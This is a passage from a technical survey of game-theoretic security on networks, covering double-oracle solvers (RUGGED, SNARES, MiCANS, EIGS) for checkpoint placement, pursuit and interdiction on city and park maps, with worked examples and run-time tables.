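A station with coverage below 1 never has two inspectors at once, because the patrols that include it sit next to each other on the line and the sampled points are 1 apart. A station with coverage of at least 1 always has an inspector. Comb sampling failed with the parallel edges because it did not take the routes into account. Here, the order along the railway prevents these overlaps.

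On a tree, the method works for patrols that start at the root, such as trips from a central subway station down one branch. Any patrol that reaches a station has also passed through every station between it and the root. Because of this nesting, a theorem about random assignments applies, and it implies that the defender can choose patrols at random in a way that produces the method's probabilities.

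It fails if a patrol can go up one branch and down another. For example, three inspectors might guard two trees, each with a root and three leaves. Each inspector can cover the root and two leaves of one tree, so there are six possible patrols. If each patrol has probability 1/2, every leaf seems to be fully covered, because two patrols include it. But on any given day one tree has at most one inspector, so at least one of its leaves is unprotected.

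If each inspector is qualified only for certain pairs of leaves, the defender's problem includes *tripartite matching* as a special case. This is the NP-hard problem of dividing three groups of equal size into compatible trios with one member from each group. Here, each trio is an inspector and the two leaves on that inspector's patrol, and protecting every leaf requires dividing all the inspectors and leaves into compatible trios.

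A game can still be easy to solve when the coverage method fails. When guards are interchangeable and each covers two neighbouring vertices, the coverage probabilities may not match any lottery on a general network, but Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr had already shown how to solve these games in polynomial time.

### Additive payoffs and network flows

When the attacker pays a fine at each meeting with the defender and then continues, the expected total payoff depends only on how often each player makes each move. Černý and colleagues use this to solve layered graph games with additive payoffs in polynomial time, even though both players move.

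They describe a mixed strategy by its *flow*, which gives the probability that the player makes each move in the time-expanded network. The probabilities of the moves out of the starting vertex add up to 1. At every later vertex, the probability of arriving equals the probability of leaving. Let *f*(*d*) be the probability that the defender makes move *d*, *h*(*a*) the probability that the attacker makes move *a*, and *Q*(*d*, *a*) the attacker's payoff when both happen. The expected payoff is

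Σ *Q*(*d*, *a*) × *f*(*d*) × *h*(*a*), summed over all pairs of moves.

The defender's best flow comes from a linear program with a second set of unknowns, one number *g*(*u*) for each vertex *u*, which stands for the most the attacker can still expect from there. The program makes *g* at the starting vertex as small as possible, on condition that

*g*(*u*) ≥ *g*(*v*) + Σ *Q*(*d*, *a*) × *f*(*d*), summed over the defender's moves *d*,

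for each move *a* of the attacker from *u* to *v*, with *g* = 0 at the end of the game. Consider a grid of 5 × 5 intersections, where each player can wait or move to a neighbouring intersection in each of 20 time steps. There are 105 possible moves per step, so the program has about 2,100 unknown flows and 525 unknown values of *g*. The number of possible patrols is in the trillions.

The defender can follow the flow without planning a whole patrol in advance. At each vertex, she picks each outgoing move with probability equal to its share of the total flow through the vertex. This strategy is *memoryless* (or *Markovian*) because her choice depends only on the current place and time, not on how she got there.

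### When the attacker needs to remember his route

With all-or-nothing payoffs, the flow no longer determines the attacker's chance of getting through. In the earlier example with two forks, the patrol covers either both upper branches or both lower ones. If the attacker tosses one coin at the start to choose between both upper and both lower branches, he gets through half the time. Tossing a new coin at each fork produces the same flow, but he then gets through only a quarter of the time.

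The single coin is the attacker's only equilibrium strategy. He gets past a patrol on the upper branches only by going down twice, and past one on the lower branches only by going up twice. His worst-case chance of success is therefore highest when he takes each of these two routes with probability 1/2, as he does with the single coin. This strategy is not memoryless, because his second choice depends on his first. If he is still free after taking the upper branch, he knows that the patrol is below and should go up again.

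One could restore a memoryless strategy by splitting the vertex at the second fork into two copies, one for attackers who came by the upper branch and one for those who came by the lower. But with 20 forks, recording every earlier choice takes about half a million copies of the vertex at the last fork.

The result changes if the patrol can also switch branches and catches the attacker only when both take the same branch. An attacker who always stays on the same side is then always caught by a patrol that goes up at one fork and down at the next. Both players do best to toss a new coin at each fork, and the attacker gets through with probability 1/4. Choosing independently at each fork is also best in any series of forks whose branches all rejoin before the next fork starts, because each fork is a separate contest. The attacker's chance of getting through the whole series is the product of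 the chances at each fork.

Černý and colleagues conjecture that a memoryless equilibrium exists more generally, whenever three conditions hold: both players have the same moves, the defender catches the attacker only by making the same move at the same time, and all final positions are worth the same. They found examples without a memoryless equilibrium when the final positions differ in value. Their experiments support the conjecture, but they do not prove it for networks whose branches cross before they rejoin.

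## Experiments with fixed checkpoints on city maps

When checkpoints stay in place all day and any one of them stops the attacker, no known method is both exact and fast on every map. However, the hardness proofs use artificial networks, so researchers wrote exact algorithms and timed them on maps of a real city.

### The double oracle algorithm

Most exact solvers for this game use the *double oracle* algorithm, which starts with a few allocations and routes and adds others only when a player could gain by using them. The algorithm comes from a 2003 robotics paper by McMahan, Gordon and Blum, *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, about a robot that has to cross a building while an adversary watches through hidden cameras. On a grid of 135 × 113 cells with 92 possible camera placements, standard software took 8,713 seconds to solve the full linear program,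 partly because it ran short of memory. The double oracle took 18 seconds and 30 rounds.

For checkpoints in a city, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Put any allocation on the defender's list and any route on the attacker's list.
2. Solve the *restricted game*, in which each player may use only the listed strategies. This gives odds for both players.
3. Search the whole map for the allocation that does best against the attacker's odds, and add it to the defender's list. The routine that does this is the defender's *best-response oracle*.
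4. Search the whole map for the route that does best against the defender's odds, and add it to the attacker's list. This is the attacker's oracle.
5. Stop if neither search has found anything better than the restricted game already offers. Otherwise return to step 2.

Step 2 solves a smaller version of the full game's linear program, with one unknown for each listed allocation and one inequality for each listed route. Its dual again gives the attacker's probability of taking each route. After 300 rounds, the program has about 300 unknowns and 300 inequalities, regardless of the city's size.

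The algorithm must stop, because the map has finitely many allocations and routes, and every round before the last adds at least one new one to the lists. A reply that beats the value of the restricted game cannot already be listed, since the odds from step 2 are the best that the listed strategies allow. When the algorithm stops, no allocation on the map would improve the defender's result against the attacker's odds, and no route would improve the attacker's result against the defender's odds. The two sets of odds are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, even if the lists hold a few hundred strategies out of billions.

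The two searches also show how far the current plan can be from the best one. If the attacker's best route against the defender's current odds earns 6, and the defender's best allocation against the attacker's current odds still loses 4, the value of the game lies between 4 and 6. A defender who can tolerate losing up to 2 more than necessary can stop searching at that point.

### Five rounds on a small map

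Three streets, S1 to S3, lead from a landing place to a square, and two bridges, B1 and B2, lead from the square to a target worth 10. The defender has one checkpoint, so there are five allocations and six routes. The bridges form the smallest cut, so the value of the game is 5, which makes the run easy to check. It starts with a checkpoint on B1 and the route S1–B1:

| Round | Listed allocations | Listed routes | Value of the restricted game | Defender's best reply (loss) | Attacker's best reply (payoff) |
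|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B1 | S1–B1 | 0 | B1 (0) | S1–B2 (10) |
| 2 | B1 | S1–B1, S1–B2 | 10 | B2 (0) | S1–B2 (10) |
| 3 | B1, B2 | S1–B1, S1–B2 | 5 | S1 (0) | S1–B2 (5) |
| 4 | B1, B2, S1 | S1–B1, S1–B2 | 0 | S1 (0) | S2–B1 (10) |
| 5 | B1, B2, S1 | S1–B1, S1–B2, S2–B1 | 5 | B1 (5) | S1–B2 (5) |

In round 3 the defender already has the best possible plan, a coin toss between the bridges. The algorithm has to continue because both of the attacker's listed routes use S1, and a checkpoint there would stop him every time. The last two rounds only give the attacker a second street, which proves that the defender can do no better than 5. In round 5 the defender has several equally good plans within the restricted game. The table assumes that the solver returns the one that uses only the bridges; otherwise the run takes longer.

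### When the lists grow long

The algorithm can add a very large number of strategies when a game is designed to be hard for it. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) describes a game in which two players each name a whole number up to some maximum. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both players name the maximum. But if the algorithm's lists start with low numbers, the best reply is never more than one above the highest number listed, because only a win by exactly one earns the extra point. The highest listed number therefore rises by at most one per round, and with a maximum of a million the algorithm may need hundreds of thousands of rounds.

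That game is not played on a street network. Zhang and Sandholm note that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for the large games people have tried to solve.

### The oracles as integer programs

An *integer program* is a linear program in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1 to represent yes-or-no decisions. A solver typically starts by allowing fractions, which quickly gives a bound on the best possible result. It then branches on one decision at a time, trying both answers, and discards every branch whose bound is worse than a solution it already has. This always finds the best answer, but the number of branches can become enormous.

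In the defender's program, *λ*ₑ is 1 if street *e* gets a checkpoint, and *z*ⱼ is 1 if the allocation blocks listed route *j*, which the attacker uses with probability *a*ⱼ to reach a target worth *T*ⱼ. The program makes the expected loss

Σⱼ (1 − *z*ⱼ) × *a*ⱼ × *T*ⱼ

as small as possible, subject to:

- *z*ⱼ ≤ Σ *λ*ₑ, summed over the streets of route *j*, so a route counts as blocked only if at least one of its streets has a checkpoint;
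- Σ *λ*ₑ ≤ *k*, summed over all streets, so the defender uses no more than *k* checkpoints;
- every *λ*ₑ is 0 or 1, and every *z*ⱼ lies between 0 and 1.

The *z*ⱼ don't need to be restricted to whole numbers. Raising a *z*ⱼ never increases the loss, so the solver can set each one to 1 wherever the first condition allows. In round 3 of the example, setting *λ* to 1 on S1 lets both *z*₁ and *z*₂ reach 1, which is how the oracle finds that checkpoint.

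The attacker's program handles one target at a time, and the attacker takes the best of the results. Now *γ*ₑ is 1 if the route uses street *e*, and *z*ᵢ is 1 if it runs into listed allocation *i*, which the defender uses with probability *x*ᵢ. For a target worth *T*, the program makes *T* × Σᵢ *x*ᵢ × (1 − *z*ᵢ) as large as possible, subject to:

- exactly one chosen street leaves the entry point, and exactly one arrives at the target;
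- at every other intersection, as many chosen streets arrive as leave;
- *z*ᵢ ≥ *γ*ₑ + *X*ᵢₑ − 1 for every street *e* and listed allocation *i*, where *X*ᵢₑ is 1 if allocation *i* covers street *e*;
- every *γ*ₑ is 0 or 1, and every *z*ᵢ is at least 0.

The first two conditions make the chosen streets join up into a route. They also permit a separate loop, but a loop can only add risk, so deleting it does no harm. In the third condition, the right-hand side is 1 only if the route uses a street that the allocation covers. If the route crosses two streets covered by the same allocation, *z*ᵢ is still 1, so the program counts that risk only once. This condition makes the program large. With 600 streets and 300 listed allocations, it adds 180,000 inequalities for each target.

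### RUGGED in southern Mumbai

In 2011 Jain and colleagues put these pieces together in a program called RUGGED and ran it on parts of the road map of southern Mumbai. They placed two to four entry points along the edge of the map, as if the attacker came from the sea, and two to four targets inspired by the attacks of 2008. On a desktop computer with 2 GB of memory, the run times in seconds were:

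| Vertices | 1 checkpoint | 2 checkpoints | 3 checkpoints | 4 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 6 | 23 | 33 |
| 129 | 7 | 33 | 486 | 3,140 |
| 252 | 17 | 626 | 2,014 | 34,345 |

The last figure is about nine and a half hours. The map with 252 vertices has at least a trillion routes, so no computer of the time could have stored the full payoff table. But adding a fourth checkpoint multiplied the run time by 17. Jain and colleagues wrote that RUGGED needed more work before the police could use it.

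The number of strategies predicted the run time poorly. RUGGED took only 108 seconds for five checkpoints on an artificial network of 40 vertices, in which every vertex has an edge to every later one. That network has about 780 edges, so the five checkpoints can be allocated in over two trillion ways, several hundred times as many as for four checkpoints on the Mumbai map.

The oracles took most of the running time, far more than the linear program for the restricted game. As on the small map, RUGGED found good plans well before it could prove they were good. On a densely connected network of 50 vertices, it came within 10 units of the optimum (1% of the highest possible target value) after about 210 rounds and reached the optimum after about 310.

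An exact solver also makes it possible to measure the error of an approximate one. Jain and colleagues compared the exact plans with those of RANGER, the program from *Urban Security* that adds up coverage. Each comparison had 30 trials with two checkpoints and three targets, whose values averaged 500. The "braid" networks are rows of vertices with two or three parallel edges between neighbours, like the network on which RANGER fails in theory. The error is the defender's expected loss in excess of the minimum:

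| Network | Vertices | Trials with a wrong plan | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbai | 45 | 90% | 215 | 721 |
| Mumbai | 129 | 100% | 250 | 489 |
| Braid | 10 | 30% | 210 | 472 |
| Braid | 20 | 37% | 259 | 599 |
| Densely connected | 10 | 100% | 191 | 273 |
| Densely connected | 20 | 100% | 80 | 117 |

The averages must cover only the trials in which RANGER was wrong. On the smaller braid networks, RANGER was wrong 30% of the time and never by more than 472, so its average error over all trials could not exceed about 142. On the smaller Mumbai map, the average error over all trials was about 194.

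Some of the error may come from comb sampling, which turned RANGER's coverage into daily allocations. A different probability distribution over allocations, with the same coverage, could have done better, though nobody had a fast way to find one. Even so, errors of this size are hard to accept when the average target is worth 500.

The streets in these tests are real, but the target values are random and an integer program computes the attacker's route. The simulated attacker knows the defender's odds exactly and picks the best of a trillion routes. This setup is suitable for timing an algorithm or checking that a plan has no weak spot. The tests are not evidence that a real gunman would know the odds, rank the buildings in the same way or search the side streets for the safest route. The same is true of tests of the faster solvers that followed.

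### SNARES and the whole city

RUGGED spends its time computing exact best replies, although in most rounds any reply that improves on the listed strategies would be enough. *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks* (Jain, Conitzer and Tambe, 2013) presents SNARES, a program that first runs a quick search for a better reply and calls the exact oracle only if that search finds no improvement. Its final answer is as exact as RUGGED's, up to a small numerical tolerance, because it still stops only when neither exact oracle can find an improvement.

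SNARES also starts with better lists of allocations and routes. The first rounds of the double oracle mostly show that the attacker will go for the most valuable target whenever a route there is open. To skip these rounds, SNARES finds the smallest cut between the entry points and that target and fills the defender's list with random allocations from the cut. For each allocation, it adds to the attacker's list the shortest route that avoids the checkpoints.

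The defender's quick search is greedy. It weights each street by the sum of *a*ⱼ × *T*ⱼ over the listed routes that use it. It puts a checkpoint on the heaviest street, removes the routes that the checkpoint blocks, recomputes the weights and repeats until it has placed all *k* checkpoints.

Suppose the attacker uses six routes, each with a weight of 1. Street P lies on routes 1, 2 and 3, street Q on routes 4, 5 and 6, and street R on routes 2, 3, 4 and 5. With two checkpoints, the greedy search picks R first, because it blocks four routes, and then P or Q, which blocks only one more. This choice blocks five routes, but P and Q together would block all six.

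The greedy search never does much worse than this, because the loss that checkpoints prevent is *submodular*, meaning that an extra checkpoint helps less the more checkpoints there already are. A checkpoint on street *e* prevents losses only on routes that no other checkpoint blocks, and adding checkpoints can only shrink that set of routes.

Let *B* be the loss that the best allocation prevents. At any step, adding all *k* streets of the best allocation to the greedy one would prevent a loss of at least *B*. Because of submodularity, at least one of these streets must by itself close at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap to *B*, and the greedy search picks a street at least as good. After *k* steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ × *B*, which is less than *B*/e, so the greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reduction. For two checkpoints the guarantee is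 75%, and in the example with P, Q and R the greedy search achieves 83%.

Jain and colleagues extended the bound to the whole run. If the defender never called the exact oracle, the final plan would lose at most 63% of the optimal loss plus 37% of the expected loss in an unguarded city under the attacker's final odds. This bound is weak when the optimal loss is small. If the best plan loses 50 and the most valuable target is worth 1,000, the bound only guarantees a loss of at most about 400. The fallback to the exact oracle therefore matters, even though SNARES rarely uses it for the defender.

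SNARES finds the attacker's route with a shortest-path search that measures distance by the risk of being stopped so far. For each intersection, it stores the allocations that the best route there has already met, so that none is counted twice. But it keeps only one route per intersection, and a discarded route can turn out to be better. Suppose one route to an intersection meets allocation X, which has probability 0.2, and another meets allocation Y, which has probability 0.3. The search keeps the first. If Y also covers the only street onward, the first route's total risk rises to 0.5, while the second's stays at 0.3. Jain and colleagues proved no bound for this search.

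They tested the parts separately on random networks made by scattering 50 points in a square and joining nearby points, with five targets and three checkpoints. RUGGED took 330 seconds on average. Starting from the cut reduced this to 77 seconds, while starting from random allocations raised it to 435, because a longer list of useless strategies slows every round. Using the quick searches for both players, without starting from the cut, reduced the time to 4.5 seconds. The exact attacker oracle had to run in only 16% of rounds, and the exact defender oracle in only 2%.

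On the Mumbai map with 252 vertices and four checkpoints, SNARES took 30.77 seconds and RUGGED took 34,345. The comparison is a little unfair, since the RUGGED figures date from 2011 and the computer used to test SNARES's parts had eight times as much memory. But the improvement was about as large on random networks with 150 vertices, where RUGGED took 6,021 seconds and SNARES took 6.5.

### Why a middle number of checkpoints is hardest

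SNARES could also solve the road network of the whole city, with 9,503 intersections and 20,416 streets. These are the average run times in seconds over 30 runs in 2013, with three entry points:

| Checkpoints | 4 targets | 8 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 27 |
| 5 | 1,209 | 7,289 |
| 10 | 27 | 130 |
| 15 | 13 | 101 |

(For eight targets, the paper's text gives the time for 15 checkpoints as the time for ten.)

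With eight targets, the run took two hours with five checkpoints and about two minutes with ten. For an explanation, the SNARES paper refers to earlier work. *The Deployment-to-Saturation Ratio in Security Games* (Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe, 2012) divides the number of guards by the number beyond which another guard brings no benefit, and reports that run times peaked when this ratio was close to 0.5. The peak appeared with eight algorithms and in three kinds of game, modelled on airport checkpoints, air marshals and patrol tours. None of these games has an attacker who travels through a network, so the ratio is only a possible explanation for the Mumbai run times.

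The same reasoning seems to apply to routes. A defender with enough checkpoints to cover a cut between all the entry points and all the targets needs only one allocation, and the oracles soon find it. A defender with a single checkpoint can protect so little that the plan concentrates on the most valuable targets. With an intermediate number of checkpoints, the defender has to balance several targets against one another. The attacker is then indifferent between many routes, and the lists must grow to hold them all.

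By a rough count, the peak is about where the ratio would predict. An intersection on this map has about four streets on average, so blocking every street at the three entry points would take about a dozen checkpoints. Five is a little under half of that. The test covered only four different numbers of checkpoints, so the true peak could lie anywhere between two and nine.

### Shrinking the map

The running times for the whole city also proved hard to reproduce. In *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games with Cut-Based Graph Contraction* (2016), Iwashita, Ohori and colleagues reimplemented SNARES and ran it on the same area of Mumbai. With five checkpoints, it often failed to finish overnight. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because their map had more than twice as many intersections, they chose the entry points and targets at random, and their program may have been less efficient.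 But it does show that hard cases can take longer than two hours.

To address this, they made the map smaller. If the police decide in advance to put checkpoints only on certain candidate streets, an attacker can move freely along all the others, provided they are two-way, so one can merge the two ends of each non-candidate street into a single point. On the small map with three streets and two bridges, choosing the bridges as candidates merges the landing place and the square, leaving only the two bridges, side by side.

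Parallel streets like these can then be merged into one edge with a *capacity*, here 2. Checkpoints on *d* randomly chosen streets out of *w* parallel ones stop the attacker with probability *d*/*w*. The small map's six routes have now become one. Iwashita and colleagues proved that the best plan for the shrunken map is also the best for the full map among plans that use only candidate streets. A police force could therefore exclude streets where a checkpoint would be impractical and still know the attacker's expected payoff exactly.

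The algorithm MiCANS chooses the candidates. It starts with a smallest cut around the most valuable target and solves the shrunken game. It then finds the targets the attacker would now choose, adds a smallest cut around them, and repeats until this adds no new streets. In one example from the paper, the defender has two checkpoints to protect targets worth 1 and 2. The first cut fully protects the more valuable target but leaves the other open, so the defender loses 1. Adding the second cut reduces the loss to 4/5, and adding the third reduces it to 2/3, which is the best possible.

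MiCANS is not always exact, because the best plan sometimes needs a cut larger than the smallest one. Iwashita and colleagues compared it with SNARES on about 23,000 small random networks. MiCANS found the optimal loss in 99.6% of them, and its worst result was 12.9% above the optimum. The comparison left out networks that SNARES could not solve, which may well be the hardest for MiCANS too. For large maps, nobody had an exact answer to compare with.

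MiCANS, however, took only 10 to 30 seconds on the Mumbai map for every setting used in the SNARES tests, including about 10 seconds to read the data. The size of the shrunken map depended mainly on the number of targets and hardly at all on the size of the city. In 400 random street networks of up to 90,000 intersections, the shrunken map always had fewer than 200 routes. When an exact answer is needed, MiCANS's allocations can be used as the starting list for SNARES, which made SNARES about five times faster in preliminary tests on small networks.

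*Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* continues work on the same game. Newer solvers often replace exact oracles with learning and sampling.

### Guards at intersections

Police at an intersection can watch all the streets that meet there, while police in the middle of a street see only that street. *A double oracle algorithm for allocating resources on nodes* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) therefore places the guards on vertices, and it gives each meeting between a guard and the attacker a detection probability. Like SNARES, the algorithm relies mainly on greedy searches and falls back on exact oracles to keep the result correct.

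Imperfect detection makes both oracles harder to compute, because an attacker may get through a guarded route. The defender's greedy search still works, since a second guard on a route adds less protection than the first.

### Smugglers who use many routes at once

*Optimal Interdiction of Illegal Network Flow* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2016) models drug smuggling across the border between the United States and Mexico as a zero-sum game. The smugglers can spread their cargo over all the roads, which attracts less attention than a convoy on one road. Each road has a capacity, which is the most they can send along it without arousing suspicion. The defender has *k* teams for a larger number of inspection stations, and a station with a team stops a fixed share of the illegal goods that pass. The smugglers know how likely each station is to have a team, and they divide their cargo among the routes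 to get as much through as possible.

Suppose a northern and a southern road can each carry 6 tonnes of smuggled goods, and each has a station where a team can stop half of what passes. The defender has one team. If the roads never meet, the smugglers fill both, and the team stops 3 tonnes wherever it goes, so randomising gains nothing. If both roads lead to a single highway that can carry only 6 tonnes, the smugglers must choose which road to use. A team that always stays in the north stops nothing, because all 6 tonnes go south. A team that picks a road at random each day, with equal probability, stops a quarter of the goods on average whichever road they take, so 4.5 tonnes get through.

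The linear program for this game assigns each road *e*, with capacity *c*ₑ, a price *u*ₑ per tonne. It minimizes Σ *c*ₑ × *u*ₑ while requiring that the prices along every route add up to at least the share of goods that gets through on that route. In the highway example, the highway's price is 0.75 and the other roads' prices are 0, so the total is 6 × 0.75 = 4.5.

The usual double oracle does not suit this game well, because a pure strategy for the smugglers is now a shipping plan for the whole network, and each round adds only one. Guo and colleagues add single routes instead, and the linear program computes how much the smugglers should send along each. The defender's side works as before, using a greedy search with the same 63% guarantee and an exact program as a backup.

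The experiments used random road networks with stations at about 30% of the locations and enough teams to staff half the stations. The double oracle could not solve networks of 50 vertices within half an hour, and the full linear program exceeded 8 GB of memory on networks of fewer than 30 vertices. The new method solved networks of 60 vertices with over 40 stations. These networks are much smaller than the map of Mumbai, but they have more stations than the 39 tactical checkpoints the US Border Patrol had along the whole southern border in 2009.

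On these networks and on models of the Laredo and San Diego sectors, the plans let through much less contraband than three simple rules did. One rule treated all stations alike, and the other two favoured stations that inspect well or see more traffic. These rules are easy to beat because none of them accounts for how smugglers would respond. The plans also did better when the simulated smugglers misjudged the probability of each allocation by up to 20%, although the smugglers still chose the best possible shipments for their mistaken estimates.

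## Experiments with defenders and attackers who both move

In the Mumbai tests, the police placed their checkpoints before the attacker set off and could put them on any streets. This is a fair model of a morning roster of roadblocks, but a poor model of a police car that has to drive to the junction where it stops someone, or of a ranger who must cross a park to reach its far side. Černý and colleagues describe a defender who can be placed anywhere as "teleporting", and they make the same criticism of ordinary security games, in which the attacker appears at the target without travelling there.

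Assuming that the defender's cars can teleport may overstate her strength, because a plan may require a car to be somewhere before it could get there. It can also understate her strength, because a real car can guard one junction early in a chase and another later.

### A chase in three steps

Suppose a robber leaves a bank, B, and wants to reach the edge of the city, X, where the police have no powers. The north road runs through junctions C and D, and the south road through junctions E and F. The only police car starts at a station, P, which has one street to D and another to F. Each street takes one time step to travel, both players may wait instead of moving, and the robber has three steps to reach X.

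The time-expanded network for this chase contains four copies of the seven places, one for each moment from step 0 to step 3, so it has 28 vertices. The street from C to D becomes an edge from "C at step 0" to "D at step 1", another from "C at step 1" to "D at step 2", and so on. Waiting at C becomes an edge from "C at step 0" to "C at step 1". Every journey is then a path through the copies:

| Journey | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
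|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robber on the north road | B | C | D | X |
| Robber on the south road | B | E | F | X |
| Car that drives to D and waits | P | D | D | D |
| Car that drives to C and waits | P | D | C | C |

The car that drives to D catches a robber on the north road, because both paths contain "D at step 2". The car that drives to C also reaches his road, but he left that junction one step earlier, so the two paths have no vertex in common. (They also pass each other between C and D, but this counts only if the interdiction function includes it.)

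If travel time is ignored, junctions C and E are as good a pair for a random checkpoint as D and F. Each pair is a minimum cut, so a coin toss between its two junctions should stop the robber half the time. When the car's driving time is counted, a coin toss between D and F still catches him half the time, but one between C and E never catches him.

For a chase of 20 steps, the network has only 147 vertices, although the car then has about 3.5 billion possible patrols.

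### Intercepting a getaway car

*Optimal Escape Interdiction on Transportation Networks* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2017) models this kind of chase as an *escape interdiction game*. A robber starts at the scene of the crime and several police teams at known positions. Each team takes the quickest route from one junction to another and waits at each for a multiple of some short interval, such as ten seconds. It catches the robber if he arrives at a junction while it is there. The robber gets 1 if he leaves the city in time and 0 otherwise. Neither side sees the other before the capture, so both choose complete plans at the start.

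Travel times depend on traffic. If a street takes time *T* when empty, can carry *C* cars an hour and has *f* cars an hour on it, crossing it takes

*T* × (1 + 0.15 × (*f*/*C*)⁴).

Driving down a street at capacity takes 15% longer than when it is empty, and with twice that traffic it takes 3.4 times as long as when empty. The robber may also drive more slowly than the traffic allows. If a team guards a bridge for two minutes and then moves on, he can slow down and cross after it has left. Since he can arrive at any moment, he has infinitely many strategies.

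Zhang and colleagues' solver, EIGS, is a double oracle that tries quick searches before exact integer programs, as SNARES does. The exact program for the robber is much slower than the one for the police, so EIGS runs it only when the quick search for the robber and both the quick and exact searches for the police have found no improvement. The answer is still exact, as with SNARES. With the usual order of calls, the solver could not solve games on a grid of 8 × 8 intersections.

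The quick search for the robber resembles the one in SNARES and also counts each patrol plan only once. What it adds is the choice of the safest arrival time at each junction. (A patrol plan here means the movements of all the teams together.)

Zhang and colleagues tested EIGS on artificial street grids with randomly missing streets and some diagonal ones. The robber started in the centre, and the standard case had four teams and ten exits. They also computed plans with RUGGED, the exact solver for fixed checkpoints, and tested them in the game with travel times against a robber who knew the plans and responded to them. RUGGED's plans did worst in every setting. RUGGED solves a different problem, so this result measures what the police lose by planning as if their cars could move instantly. When Zhang and colleagues changed the actual travel times by up to 15%, EIGS did worse but still beat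 RUGGED.

For larger maps, the researchers simplified the game. In their program RedAD, each team drives to one junction and stays there, and the robber always drives at full speed. They proved that slowing down never helps him against teams that stay put, because arriving earlier can only help him pass a junction before a team gets there. The simplification therefore restricts only the teams, which can't move on to a second junction. RedAD also removes junctions where no team ever stands and replaces them with direct links. It handled 324 intersections, which the researchers estimated to be roughly the size of a police district, with results close to those of EIGS. On these grids, then, the police gained little from moving again once they had planned to reach the right junctions in time.

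### Pursuit, bombs and supply lines

The layered graph games of Černý and colleagues apply the same construction to other contests. In the *pursuit* version, the attacker only has to avoid the patrol until time runs out. In the *anti-terrorism* version, he has to set up a bomb, so the network must also record his progress. If the bomb takes three steps, each place gets extra vertices that mean "one step done" and "two steps done". Delay reduces the attacker's payoff in the *logistical interdiction* version, which is about supplies, and raises it in the *persistent threat* version, which is about raiders and hackers.

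Each side follows a single path in these games, whereas Zhang and colleagues allow several teams. A defender with two cars would need a vertex for every pair of positions, so the map of Lower Manhattan used in the tests would have 7,569 vertices per time step instead of 87.

That map has 87 places and 191 streets, after the researchers merged nearby intersections. They also used a 5 × 5 grid from which they removed a few streets at random for each player, as if only one side could drive against the traffic. On both maps they compared the linear program for the whole game with a double oracle. The linear program could not solve even modest games within the six-hour limit.

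The researchers sped up the double oracle further by stopping each search for a best reply after one second, since the integer-program solver usually finds a good reply early and spends the rest of its time proving that no better one exists. In every twentieth round they let the search finish, so that the final check on the equilibrium was valid. On Lower Manhattan, this made the algorithm up to about three times faster.

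Deleting routes that the equilibrium had not used for 50 rounds, to keep the lists short, did not help. Apart from the first 50 or so, almost every route became useful again in combination with others.

The equilibria used very few of the available routes. The algorithm's lists were only about two to five times as long as the equilibria needed, so it wasted little computation on unnecessary routes. This is why the method works on games with billions of paths.

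### Why a larger game can be easier

The third map was Minnewaska State Park in New York, with 138 places and 201 links, where the attackers are poachers. The researchers placed four animal habitats at random. Each place's value was the sum, over the habitats, of the habitat's animal score divided by its distance from that place. They then gave the players more and more time.

Run times rose at first but fell once the game had about 10¹⁰ paths, and they varied greatly from one set of habitats to another. This happened because, under the division rule, a place 10 metres from a habitat is worth a hundred times as much as one a kilometre away. When the extra time brought such a place within reach, the poacher almost always went there, and the larger game had a simpler solution. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with the same habitats but with values that level off close to the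 animals, and the anomaly disappeared.

Another experiment varied the penalty for delay on a fixed 5 × 5 grid. Games in which the attacker's supplies lose value quickly were easy to solve, because the attacker rushes for an exit and accepts the risk. As the penalty shrank, the attacker had to be less predictable, and the equilibrium needed more routes. Run times rose sharply when staying longer became profitable, because the attacker then has to dodge the patrol for the whole game.

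The Bakhmut map, the largest of the four, has 721 places and 1,229 roads. Ukrainian supplies enter at two points in the west and head for three places on the front line, while Russian forces try to intercept them. The delay penalty mattered less on this map. The two sides start far apart, so most early moves only bring them closer to the front, and the important choices come late.

Černý and colleagues conclude that target values and network structure often affect run times more than size does. The evidence is good for target values, because the researchers changed them while keeping the map the same. It is weaker for network structure, because the four maps differ in too many ways to show which feature affected run times. Size still matters. Longer games normally took longer to solve, which is why the fall in run times at Minnewaska stood out.

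### Supply runs against fixed attacks

One way to handle larger maps is to let only one side move. *Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) presents such a model for military supply vehicles, developed with the US Office of Naval Research. Here the researchers want to help the traveller, and an enemy tries to block the way. Before the trip, the enemy chooses which roads to attack, within a budget, and those roads stay dangerous throughout. The blocker can again appear anywhere, which is more plausible for strikes on bridges than for patrols.

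In this model, an attack adds a penalty to the travel time instead of ending the trip, much like the delays in the model of Israeli and Wood. Unlike in their model, the traveller chooses a route without seeing which roads the enemy has attacked. Because times and penalties add up along the route, the traveller's best reply is an ordinary shortest path, where the length of each road is its travel time plus the probability of an attack times the penalty. Any route planner can find this path, even one that accounts for a truck's turning circle.

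The enemy's best reply is a *knapsack problem*, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. A road's weight is the cost of attacking it, and its value is the penalty multiplied by the probability that the vehicle uses it. Suppose the budget is 4. A bridge on half of the routes, with a penalty of 3, costs 4 to attack and yields 1.5. Two ordinary roads with a penalty of 1, each on 80% of the routes, cost 2 apiece and yield 1.6 together, so the enemy should attack them instead. (The paper's formula for an item's value also includes the travel time, which the vehicle pays whether or not there is an attack. The time should not count.)

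The researchers planned three trips on real road maps, with a penalty of 3 for an attacked bridge and 1 for any other attacked road. To judge the plans, they assumed that an attack destroys the vehicle with probability 0.5 on a bridge and 0.2 elsewhere. With an enemy budget of 6, the vehicle's chances of getting through were:

| Trip | Junctions on the map | Random plan | Fastest route | Best fixed route against the attacks |
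|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miramar to Carlsbad, California | 10,440 | 70% | 3% | 10% |
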